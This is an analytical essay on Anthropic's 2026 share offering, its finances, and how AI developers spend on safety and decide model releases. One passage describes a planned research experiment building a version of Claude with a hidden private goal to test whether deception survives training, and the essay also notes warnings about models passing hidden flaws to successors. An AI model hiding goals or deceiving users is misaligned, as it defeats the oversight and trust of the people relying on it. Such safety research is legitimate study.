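The 2025 figures come from Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, the figures for the first half of 2026 from the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), and the latest figures from the Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

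Anthropic's net losses are misleading because they come mostly from the rise in the company's own value. Anthropic had raised money with convertible notes, a form of debt that the lender can exchange for shares. If a lender holds a $1 billion note that it can exchange for shares now worth $5 billion, Anthropic has to record the extra $4 billion as a loss, even though it has not paid out any money. Such changes in value made up $94.3 billion of its $104 billion net loss between January and September, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*.

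The operating loss better reflects how the business is doing. Over those nine months, Anthropic's revenue of $33.2 billion covered about 96% of its operating expenses. Computing and infrastructure cost $18.8 billion, more than half of those expenses.

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. CNN Chile reports that it returned to a loss in the third, mainly because it spent $5 billion on short-term computing capacity, which is much more expensive than capacity under multiyear contracts, and recorded $2 billion of costs for its donation programme. Waiting customers or a competitor pulling ahead would give a company a much stronger reason to pay extra for computing this summer than a plan for the coming century alone would.

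Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of September and still had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so investors are mostly funding its future work. It has agreed to buy or lease about $895.4 billion of goods and services, nearly all of it computing. The contracts run as late as 2045, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*.

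### Does Anthropic need AGI to pay its bills?

About $447.5 billion of the computing commitments fall before the end of 2030, or roughly $105 billion a year. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion a year, which would not cover the computing alone. If computing stayed at 55% of its costs, total costs would be around $193 billion a year, nearly three times that revenue.

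That is a lot of growth, but it does not require AI that ends disease. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% between the second quarter and the third, and three more quarters like that would more than triple it. The company warns investors that it does not expect to keep growing at comparable rates. Still, someone with no view about the long-term future could reasonably sign the contracts on the basis of these figures.

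Such a person could also be badly wrong. A Los Angeles Times column points out that Anthropic must pay for much of this capacity whether or not it uses it, while many of its customers can stop spending whenever they like. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. In the same column, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues that AI has brought "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside the technology industry. If he is right, customers may also be paying for benefits they only expect, and their purchases would be weaker evidence of lasting demand than they look.

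Some customers may also be other AI developers who use Claude's answers to train their own systems, a practice called distillation. Asianet Newsable notes that Anthropic has been trying to limit distillation, and that the amended filing gives no further detail on how much revenue comes from it.

Anthropic's suppliers have their own reasons for investing. The six companies in the private sale were AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, which design or make chips, rent out computing, or do both. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* reports that Anthropic expects to spend up to $114.5 billion with Alphabet's Google by 2033, and the Los Angeles Times reports commitments of $44.9 billion to Microsoft. If a supplier invests $1 billion and Anthropic spends it on the supplier's chips, the supplier has in effect traded chips for shares. The supplier can profit from that trade without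 sharing Anthropic's vision, as long as Anthropic can keep paying for its other orders.

### How recursive self-improvement became a business plan

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, was once mainly a subject of speculation about the far future, but it now matters to Anthropic's business. Mowshowitz considers it the core of the company's plan and interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its competitors without it.

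This closely resembles the sequence van Lente described, in which a promise turns into a requirement. But Anthropic would probably keep the plan even if everyone there stopped believing in a transformed civilisation, because automated research is useful for more ordinary reasons. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to the company's own figures in Financial Express. Anthropic's revenue per employee over the previous twelve months was more than $6.6 million, up from $1.4 million a year earlier. Any software company would want results like those, even if the revenue figure owes as much to strong demand as to automation.

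Anthropic also warns that models could pass hidden flaws on to their successors, and that new models might arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate them and add safeguards, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. If Anthropic is right that it must automate its research to keep up, competition is pushing it towards something it considers dangerous.

### Warning investors about extinction

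Anthropic tells investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Few companies have said anything like this about their own industry while asking the public for money, but the warning doesn't prove that Anthropic is sincere.

Anthropic's warning to investors about existential risk is weaker evidence than it seems, because companies that sell shares have a legal reason to list everything that might go wrong. Shareholders can sue over a risk that managers knew about and left out. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic plays down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and trying to sound like a normal company. The warning does show that Anthropic has not dropped its earlier views for the sake of the sale.

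The warning did not deter investors. Anthropic first planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, then sold about 980 million at $83. The shares opened at $111.50 on the first day of trading. The buyers may not have believed the warning, but even someone who did could sensibly have bought shares. The risk of extinction is a reason to campaign against AI but hardly a reason to prefer one investment to another, because if AI kills everyone, people who bought government bonds will do no better than people who bought Anthropic shares.

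A disaster that most people survive is different, because it could ruin Anthropic without ruining other companies. But shareholders would lose at most what they paid for their shares. Anthropic warns that the damage might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. Victims and the public would then bear much of the remaining cost.

Investors may give more weight to near-term safety concerns than to the risk of extinction. Trevor Noren of the research firm Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times (*Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026) that the immediate issue is what misbehaving models mean for Anthropic's ability to grow.

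### Who can overrule the shareholders?

Shareholders seeking profit could in principle force a company to abandon its vision, but they cannot do so at SpaceX or Anthropic. Musk holds about 82% of the votes at SpaceX. Anthropic's seven founders jointly control a special share with 50.1% of the votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors.

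International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* explains when the founders' control ends. If the group that holds the special share includes fewer than three founders for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share disappears. Until then, Mowshowitz writes, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety.

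On the day trading began, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not "bend to either business or political pressure". The founders' votes allow them to keep that promise even if other shareholders object. As at SpaceX, these votes would be equally useful to founders who simply wanted to stay in charge.

Anthropic plans to give 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, according to Kahawatungu. Those shares would be worth at least $55 billion at the offer price. A company interested only in profit would be unlikely to give away so much, but a general wish to do good could explain the gift without any particular view of the far future.

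### Valuations have followed revenue

If investors were paying mainly for the vision, Anthropic's value would probably depend little on its sales. Amodei's hopes for AI have changed much less since 2024 than the company's revenue has.

| | Valuation | Yearly revenue at the pace of the time | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $61 billion | $1.4 billion | 44 |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $46 billion | 21 |
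| November 2026, at the offer price | $1.5 trillion | $68 billion | 22 |

Anthropic's value rose about 25-fold while its revenue rose nearly 50-fold, so revenue growth is more than enough to account for the increase in value. The comparison is rough because the first revenue figure, from Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*, may cover a shorter period than the other two, which are revenue for the second and third quarters of 2026 multiplied by four.

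The vision could still affect how high the share price is. A company worth 22 times its yearly revenue has to grow a great deal to justify its price, and some buyers may be thinking of AGI when they imagine that growth. Others may only be assuming that past growth will continue. Analysts disagreed widely about the shares. Morningstar estimated a fair value of $92, while Melius Research expected the price to reach $155 within two years.

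The vision may also have helped to produce the revenue. Before Anthropic had any sales, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried paid for research that led to Claude. Without them, the company might have started later or not at all. If so, the vision explains the first few hundred million dollars better than it explains the hundred billion that followed.

### Companies with nothing to sell

Safe Superintelligence is a better test, because its investors had no sales to judge. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in June 2024 and announced that its first product would be a safe superintelligence. Investors gave it $1 billion within three months and about $2 billion more by April 2025, by which time they had valued it at $32 billion. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, a few months before it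 released a product.

A company with no revenue can raise billions of dollars on promises about the future. The founders' reputations also mattered at Safe Superintelligence, since an unknown engineer with the same plan would have raised far less. Even if the technology failed, investors could hope that a larger company would buy the business for its staff. Meta tried to buy the company in 2025 and hired one of its founders when Ilya Sutskever, another founder, refused.

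Not all the investors shared Sutskever's worries. One was Andreessen Horowitz, the firm of the accelerationist Marc Andreessen. He could back a company devoted to safety because he expected superintelligence to be valuable, and perhaps also because he expected to sell the shares at a profit long before it arrived.

The sums are also small by the industry's standards. Safe Superintelligence's $3 billion is less than 3% of what Anthropic raised in November 2026. During a boom, a vision and a famous founder could apparently attract a few billion dollars, far less than companies with fast-growing sales could raise.

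### Research or service?

A company can use its computing power to serve current customers or to develop new models. Sales directly explain the first use. Research depends more on expectations about the future, although much of it goes into products that the company will release within months.

The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and training and $2 billion on serving users. OpenAI's revenue that year was about $3.7 billion, less than the estimated spending on research and training alone, so investors had to cover the difference. Sutskever argued in 2025 that his company's research budget was not as small as it looked, because larger competitors had to use so much of their computing to serve users.

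Anthropic has moved quickly from depending on investors to depending on customers. According to the Los Angeles Times, in 2025 it spent $7.33 billion on computing to train and run its models, about 1.6 times its revenue. In the first nine months of 2026, it spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure, less than 60% of its revenue.

These totals combine research and service to customers, and separating the two sharply may be misleading. Anthropic treats the chips it gets from different suppliers as a single pool and assigns them wherever they are most productive, so capacity rented to serve customers could be used to train the next model. Investors may therefore end up funding both the pursuit of AGI and service to customers, even if they care about only one of them.

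### Why OpenAI did not list its shares in 2026

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus. OpenAI also filed confidentially that month, but the Los Angeles Times reported that by the end of September Altman had signalled that the company would not go ahead with the offering while safety risks were mounting. The same week, OpenAI held back a new model that had done badly in safety evaluations.

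If safety was the real reason OpenAI put off selling shares, the choice could be costly, since Anthropic went on to raise $107.3 billion. Staying private would make caution easier, because a private company can delay a product without explaining itself to new shareholders. But Business Today reported that shares in AI and chip companies had been falling, so OpenAI might have received a poor price. It would also have had to describe its recent incidents in a document that carries legal liability. All of these reasons concern events in 2026, not the distant future. The cost is also uncertain, because OpenAI could still sell its shares later, possibly for more.

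## How much do AI developers spend on safety, and on which harms?

In the draft prospectus that investors saw in September 2026, Anthropic warned that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers. It described the returns on safety research spending as unclear and, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, did not disclose the amount.

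Anthropic's published accounts don't show how much it spends on safety. They give only a combined figure for computing and infrastructure, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* puts at $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026. SpaceX's figure for capital expenditure on AI doesn't show safety spending separately either, and OpenAI's filing is still confidential. Alphabet and Meta, which have been public companies for years, report research and development as a single total.

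### What counts as safety?

Even if every company published a safety budget, the figures would be hard to compare, because "safety" can mean different kinds of work. Mark Zuckerberg told a US Senate committee in January 2024 that Meta had about 40,000 people working on safety and security and had spent around $5 billion on it in the past year. He was talking about work on Meta's social networks, such as removing harmful posts and looking for accounts that prey on children. That work is valuable but has little to do with keeping advanced AI under control.

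The same work can make a model safer and easier to sell, and some of the industry's most profitable research began as safety research. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method of training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, which they hoped would help people control systems whose goals are hard to write down. OpenAI later used the method to turn a program that continued any text into ChatGPT, which answers questions.

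Amodei sees this overlap as a strength. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports his argument that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that the world needs such models to avoid disaster. If he is right, a company that cared only about profit would still pay for a good deal of safety research. Finding the influence of a long-term vision therefore requires looking for work that customers would not pay for.

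Vox described a likely example in 2023. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wanted to build a version of Claude that deceived its users. It would have a public goal, such as giving helpful answers, and a private goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. His team would then apply the standard training methods and see whether the deception survived. Customers have no need for such a model, but people who fear that a future AI will hide its goals would want to know the result.

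Anthropic argues that it must build more powerful AI to make AI safer, which The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models* calls a paradox. This argument makes it even harder to separate safety spending from other spending. A manager who took it literally could count the whole training budget as safety spending, much as officials in the nanotechnology programme once counted water filters.

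### OpenAI's promise of 20%

The best-documented pledge came from OpenAI, which said on 5 July 2023 that it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to working out how to control AI much smarter than people. It announced a team for this called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, with a four-year deadline.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team the same week. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". A few days later, Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune*, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. One of them said nobody had explained whether the promise meant 20% every year or 20% in total over the four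 years.

Even if OpenAI had kept its pledge, the team could have received far less than the fifth of the company's computing that the pledge seemed to promise. If OpenAI's computing power had supplied 100 units of work in the first year and then doubled annually, it would have supplied 1,500 units over four years. A team that received 20 units every year would have got 80, or about 5% of the total. At 5 units a year, it would have got 20, or just over 1%.

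OpenAI disputed that it had given up on safety. Altman agreed with Leike that the company had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it. The company said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its other research. In August 2024, after US senators asked about the pledge, Altman described it as a commitment of at least 20% of computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company".

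That version might be more generous, since it seems to cover computing power that OpenAI acquired after July 2023. But it is also much easier to satisfy, because the original promise was about controlling superintelligence, while safety across a whole company can include stopping ChatGPT from helping fraudsters. Neither version came with figures that outsiders could check.

The most likely reason for the shortfall is that chips were scarce and ChatGPT had made them extremely valuable. Giving a fifth of them to a team with nothing to sell would have been expensive, and by these accounts OpenAI did not do it. Critics usually worry that fear of superintelligence takes resources from present needs. Here, resources went to products instead of superintelligence safety, but they did not go to people harmed by those products either.

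### What happened to the safety teams

Several other OpenAI researchers left in the same period. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance there, told *Fortune* in August 2024 that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and that about 16 remained. That October, the company dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI. In February 2026, it broke up its small Mission Alignment group and reassigned its members.

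Google DeepMind researchers reported in August 2024 that the company's team working on existential risk from AI had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to generative AI products. xAI promised a finished safety framework by May 2025 but did not publish one until August.

In August 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy, the largest known transfer of this kind. The move probably helps with long-term risks, because a company cannot control how people use a dangerous model after someone steals it. But all three areas also matter to paying customers today, so the engineers would be useful even if nobody worried about superintelligence.

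These reorganisations are weak evidence about total spending. If a company breaks up a team of thirty and all thirty continue the same research in other departments, it has not cut its spending on that research. But they may find it harder to object to a product when their manager is responsible for selling it, and an organisation chart cannot show how often that happens.

### Six percent of one week's computing

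In the most direct measure published so far, Anthropic reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety work. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the share was about 12% for the research and development that AI systems drive. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) explains that safety work here includes alignment, tests of what models can do, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

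Anthropic calls both figures conservative, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. It also warns that computing is an imperfect measure, because a safety project can take months of a researcher's time but use very few chips. Reading a model's answers for signs of deception adds little to the total, while a single training run can dominate it.

Measuring safety's share of research computing over a single week can mislead, because the share depends on what other research is running. Suppose research uses 100 units of computing, including 6 for safety and 50 for a large training run. When the run ends and its chips go back to serving customers, research uses 50 units, and safety still uses 6. Safety's share has doubled to 12% without any additional safety work. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside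 frontier labs* that it expects the numbers to shift if developers agree to slow down. Readers could easily mistake such a shift for a change in developers' priorities.

Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September, or nearly $40 billion a year at that rate. If half of it went to research and development, 6% of that would be roughly $1.2 billion a year. If only a quarter did, it would be roughly $600 million. The company has not published the split, so the true number could be outside this range, but it is probably far more than any charity spends on the same problems. It is also a small part of what Anthropic spends on making Claude more capable.

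### People, papers and grades

The field also looks small when measured by the number of people in it. Stephen McAleese, a software engineer who tracks the subject, estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety worldwide and 500 on related work such as policy. He mainly counted people concerned with catastrophic risk, so his total would usually exclude someone who studies bias in hiring software.

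Counts of safety papers depend even more on how safety is defined. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University found that about 2% of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 were about safety. Oscar Delaney and colleagues counted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse. A broader definition that also includes bias and reliability gives several hundred papers by companies.

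The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, had eight outside experts grade eight companies for its December 2025 AI Safety Index. The experts used 35 indicators, from safety frameworks to whistleblower protection. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D.

The index grades companies separately on current harms and existential safety, and none scored above a D on existential safety. If fear of extinction had pulled resources away from everything else, the companies would probably be better prepared for it. However, the index does not measure spending, and a company can improve its grade by publishing policies it already had. The institute may also grade existential safety harshly because it considers the danger urgent, but it has no obvious reason to grade the other categories generously.

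### Which harms do the papers address?

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, made the most detailed comparison of what companies and universities study. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used an AI model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight subjects.

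Many papers have authors from several institutions, so credit for each paper was split by author. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company was credited with half a paper. By this count, the universities produced 3,578 papers and the companies 1,527. Safety and reliability accounted for about 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

The companies devoted a larger share of their published research to safety, but they concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Research on ethics and bias came overwhelmingly from universities.

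Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words about high-risk uses and harms that appear once a product is in use. 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers matched.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | University papers for each company paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
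| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |

Companies wrote almost as many papers on accuracy as universities did, although they wrote far fewer papers overall. These papers are mainly about false statements and coding errors, which annoy customers and lose sales. Companies wrote very little about misinformation, which mostly hurts people other than their customers. The profit motive explains quite well why a company would study coding errors but not spam, whereas a belief that superintelligence is the main danger does not.

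Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and "x-risk" ideology, the view that the main concern is existential risk from the model itself. They point out that alignment research grew out of that philosophy, and that OpenAI's earlier work paid more attention to misuse of its products. But they did not test how much each cause contributed. Their evidence would look much the same if companies had simply stopped publishing embarrassing findings about their own products.

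The search words are also crude, because a paper that mentions finance may be about using AI to predict share prices. By the study's percentages, only about 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical papers were safety research. So the 4% and 6% overstate how much research there was on these harms, and the gap between companies and universities might be wider or narrower than it appears.

Companies may also do much of this work without publishing it. They have records of how people use their products that outsiders lack, and they employ staff to block abuse. Strauss and colleagues left out the technical reports that Anthropic and OpenAI publish with new models, and they found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their collection, although every large developer filters its products. Secrecy is a different problem from neglect, but it is still a problem because outside researchers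 cannot check or improve work they cannot see.

### Neglect before the boom

Machine-learning researchers were already paying little attention to social harms long before companies had large teams working on superintelligence. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), by Abeba Birhane, Pratyusha Kalluri and colleagues, examined 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019. The researchers read each one and noted which qualities its authors presented as valuable.

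Nearly all the papers emphasized performance, and most emphasized qualities such as efficiency and novelty. Only 15% connected the work to a need in society, and 1% discussed how it might do harm. Over the decade between the two groups of papers, the share with authors at companies rose from 24% to 55%.

Other engineers built on the most cited papers at technical conferences, though these papers are not a fair sample of all AI research because someone studying discrimination would often publish elsewhere. If concern about existential risk had displaced a strong tradition of studying present harms, some of that tradition should be visible in the earlier papers, but there is hardly any sign of it.

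### Who do donors pay?

Philanthropists pay for much of the safety research outside companies. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is probably the largest donor concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. McAleese estimated that it spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023. In early 2025 it offered $40 million in a single call for technical research proposals.

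Donors concerned with present harms have promised at least as much. In November 2023 ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced more than $200 million for work on subjects such as democracy, workers' rights and holding AI companies to account. In October 2025 another group of ten, with many of the same members, launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme. Some of that money is for education and culture, and some may already have been available under another name.

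These figures do not establish that present harms receive more money, because a five-year pledge is not comparable with a year's grants and neither total is complete. They do make it hard to argue that existential risk dominates philanthropic funding. The donors also largely differ, as do their aims. If Coefficient Giving lost interest in superintelligence, it might well spend more on malaria or farm animals, which it also funds. The Omidyar Network, which helped fund the study by Strauss and colleagues, would presumably have supported research on AI in everyday use either way.

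Humanity AI's $100 million a year is about what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure every day and a half in the first nine months of 2026.

### Has the far future displaced the present?

The universities' rates give a rough idea of what the companies might have published otherwise. At the universities' 6% rate for papers on high-risk uses and harms, the five companies would have published about 93 in five years instead of 67. At the universities' 12% rate for papers on safety and reliability, they would have published about 60 fewer.

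Those numbers are compatible with displacement. A company may have hired alignment researchers with money that would otherwise have paid for studies of medical chatbots. But the companies also published nearly 1,300 papers that were not about safety or reliability, and they could have produced the missing 26 by giving up one in fifty of those, without cutting alignment research. The universities are also an imperfect comparison. According to Strauss and colleagues, the same philosophy has influenced them, so the companies' shortfall could understate the vision's effect. But universities also have no products to protect, which would make the shortfall overstate that effect.

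Anthropic also uses only a small share of its computing, 6%, for safety. Moving all of that to building better models would have a modest effect on its products. The company could study present harms on the same scale by taking another 6% from the remaining 94%. It has committed $200 million to work with governments on AI's effects on economies and society, according to Hindustan Times. That is about 1% of what it spent on computing and infrastructure in nine months.

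OpenAI and Anthropic raise some of the money for making models more capable by describing what AI will do for humanity. This vision of abundance could therefore have displaced work on present harms, even if fear of extinction did not. No developer has published a budget that would show whether this has happened.

The idea that work on long-term risks displaces work on present harms is more plausible within a small team, because its working hours are fixed. In 2023 Anthropic urged companies, policymakers and civil society to devote very serious effort to preparing for transformative AI, and a researcher who follows that advice may have no time left to study biased medical advice. Historians could trace such a choice at the Atomic Energy Commission because records of Milton Shaw's budgets and rejected projects survived, but nobody outside the AI companies has seen the equivalent records.

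The known cases in which a safety team lost its resources suggest that safety work competes mainly with product development, not with safety work on other harms. OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on dangers that might be years away and could not get the chips it was due. Meta's Responsible AI team worked largely on present problems such as bias, at a company whose chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, dismissed fears of extinction. The Meta team's members went to work on generative AI products.

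## Do long-term visions change when and how models are released?

Outsiders cannot see most of what a developer spends on safety, but they can see when it releases a model and often when it withholds one. Withholding a finished model usually loses the developer money, so it could be evidence that a long-term vision influenced the decision. But people who share the same expectations of powerful AI disagree about whether to release it early or late.

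### Release early or hold back

OpenAI follows a policy it calls "iterative deployment", releasing a series of gradually more capable systems instead of building a very powerful one in private and then launching it. In its 2023 plan for AGI, OpenAI argued that this gives people and governments time to adapt while the systems are still fairly weak. Developers also learn how people misuse their products, which is hard to predict in a laboratory.

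Suppose a new model makes it easy to imitate voices. Fraudsters will start calling people in the voices of their relatives, and banks will change how they check a caller's identity. If the next model can also imitate faces, the banks will already have had some practice in adapting their checks.

Early release works only if society can recover from each mistake. If a model could teach an amateur to start a pandemic, a single release might cause irreversible harm. The case for holding back therefore depends on the worst thing people could do with the next model, or that it could do by itself. Early release may have been right for the chatbots of 2022 but wrong for a model that can break into a hospital's computers. OpenAI allowed for this in 2023, when it wrote that it would significantly change its plans if the balance between benefits and harms shifted.

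Withholding a model from sale has a drawback, because the developer can still use it to build the next one. When Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, Musk replied that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would protect people from misuse for a while but leave them less prepared for later capabilities.

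Iterative deployment is also weak evidence of a company's motives, because it means selling each model when it is ready, which a company interested only in profit would do anyway.

### The argument from rivalry with China

Amodei rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In a 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, he explained the stakes by comparing very powerful AI to a country of ten million people who could all win Nobel Prizes in any field. Such AI would speed up a nation's science and economy, and probably strengthen its military and intelligence services. After a summit in Paris that year, Anthropic similarly urged governments to pay more attention to keeping democracies in the lead.

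This argument leaves American developers room to use part of their lead for safety, though people often treat it as a reason to go as fast as possible. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A six-week delay would use up between a ninth and a quarter of that lead, while a year's delay would use up all of it. A longer lead would give developers more time, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Amodei also supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

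Rivalry with China can even be a reason to release models slowly, because Chinese developers can train their own systems on a model's answers once it is on sale. The rivalry is therefore a stronger reason to train models quickly than to release them quickly. It also explains little about competition between American companies, since the United States does not fall behind China if OpenAI launches a model a month after Anthropic.

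Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, and that the worry about China is manageable. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* dismissed Amodei's call to slow down as an attempt to hold China back and preserve American dominance. American developers would profit from weaker Chinese competitors. That does not make the argument about China false, but like Kennedy's race to the Moon, it can win support whether or not the rival is close behind.

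### Meta's case for open release

Meta used to publish the weights of its main models. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who has them and suitable computers can run and change the model. Mark Zuckerberg argued in July 2024 that open release would spread the benefits of AI, stop a few companies from holding all the power, and let more people find faults. He thought closed models would put American start-ups and universities at a disadvantage without keeping the technology from China, whose spies could steal the models.

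Meta also had commercial reasons to give its models away. It earns its money from advertising, so it loses little by doing so, and Zuckerberg did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's AI as it had depended on Apple's phones.

A developer that sells access to a model can withdraw it or add safeguards if something goes wrong, but nobody can recall published weights. In his July 2025 letter on superintelligence, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. Meta has since kept some models closed. Fear of misuse could explain the change, but so could cost, because shareholders are less likely to accept giving away a model that cost billions of dollars to build.

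### Three early decisions

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one to produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had no product to sell at the time, so it gave up little by waiting, and its main fear was misuse in the near future.

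Anthropic's decision not to release Claude in the summer of 2022 was much more expensive. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that it probably cost the company billions of dollars. Amodei knew that a release could bring fame and fortune, the article says, but he worried that it would set off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. Amodei said in 2024 that he suspected the decision was right, but that this was "not totally clear-cut".

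A company of about 50 people might have struggled to serve millions of customers, and nobody knew how popular chatbots would become. But if Amodei feared a race, he almost certainly expected competitors to want what Claude could do. No accident or law had forced him to hold Claude back either. The decision is therefore unusually good evidence that a vision of catastrophe affected a release, though it may have delayed the race by only a few months.

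OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 is evidence that long-term visions do not always determine when models are released. In July, the *Washington Post* reported that members of the safety team had felt pressure to finish their tests in about a week to meet the launch date, and that the company had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. It presented the model the day before Google's annual developer conference, so competition is the most likely reason for the hurry.

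### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic would not release a model that was too dangerous for its existing safeguards, and would pause training if necessary. Keeping this promise could have cost the company a great deal.

Anthropic loosened the policy in stages. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, it replaced some numerical limits with vaguer ones in October 2024, and SaferAI, an outside group that grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the third of its safety levels. It had promised in 2023 to define the fourth level before reaching the third, including the tests that would show a model was approaching it, but Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety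 Commitments* found that it had not fully done so. Anthropic called the 2023 version outdated and said its current policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause. Anthropic replaced it with nonbinding safety goals, regular risk reports and, in some cases, outside review. It reasoned that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace. It uses the same argument to justify building frontier models. No incident, law or lawsuit required the change. Anthropic lost nothing by it, and raised $30 billion from investors the same month. Competition explains the change well, whether one accepts Anthropic's reasoning or takes a more cynical view of its motives.

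A voluntary policy can be useful even if a company can abandon it, because governments find it easier to require something that several developers already do, such as publishing risk reports. But the original promise was meant to stop the company from training the next model, and a risk report only makes the danger public.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos model was unusually good at finding security holes in software. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reports that the company kept the model from the general public and let selected partners use a preview version to find and close such holes. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, quotes Amodei, who wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

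Anthropic's accounts suggest that it took in roughly $11 billion during those four months. If a general release would have raised that by 10%, the delay cost about $1.1 billion. The 10% is a guess, and the true loss may be smaller because Anthropic might not have had enough chips to offer such a large model to everyone.

The restriction was probably costly, but a company with no long-term vision could have made the same choice. The immediate danger was that criminals would use Mythos to attack hospitals, banks or power companies within weeks. Victims might then have sued. According to CBS News, Anthropic has told investors that people could sue it over harm caused by its models. The restricted release also showed large companies how useful Mythos was, which may have helped later sales.

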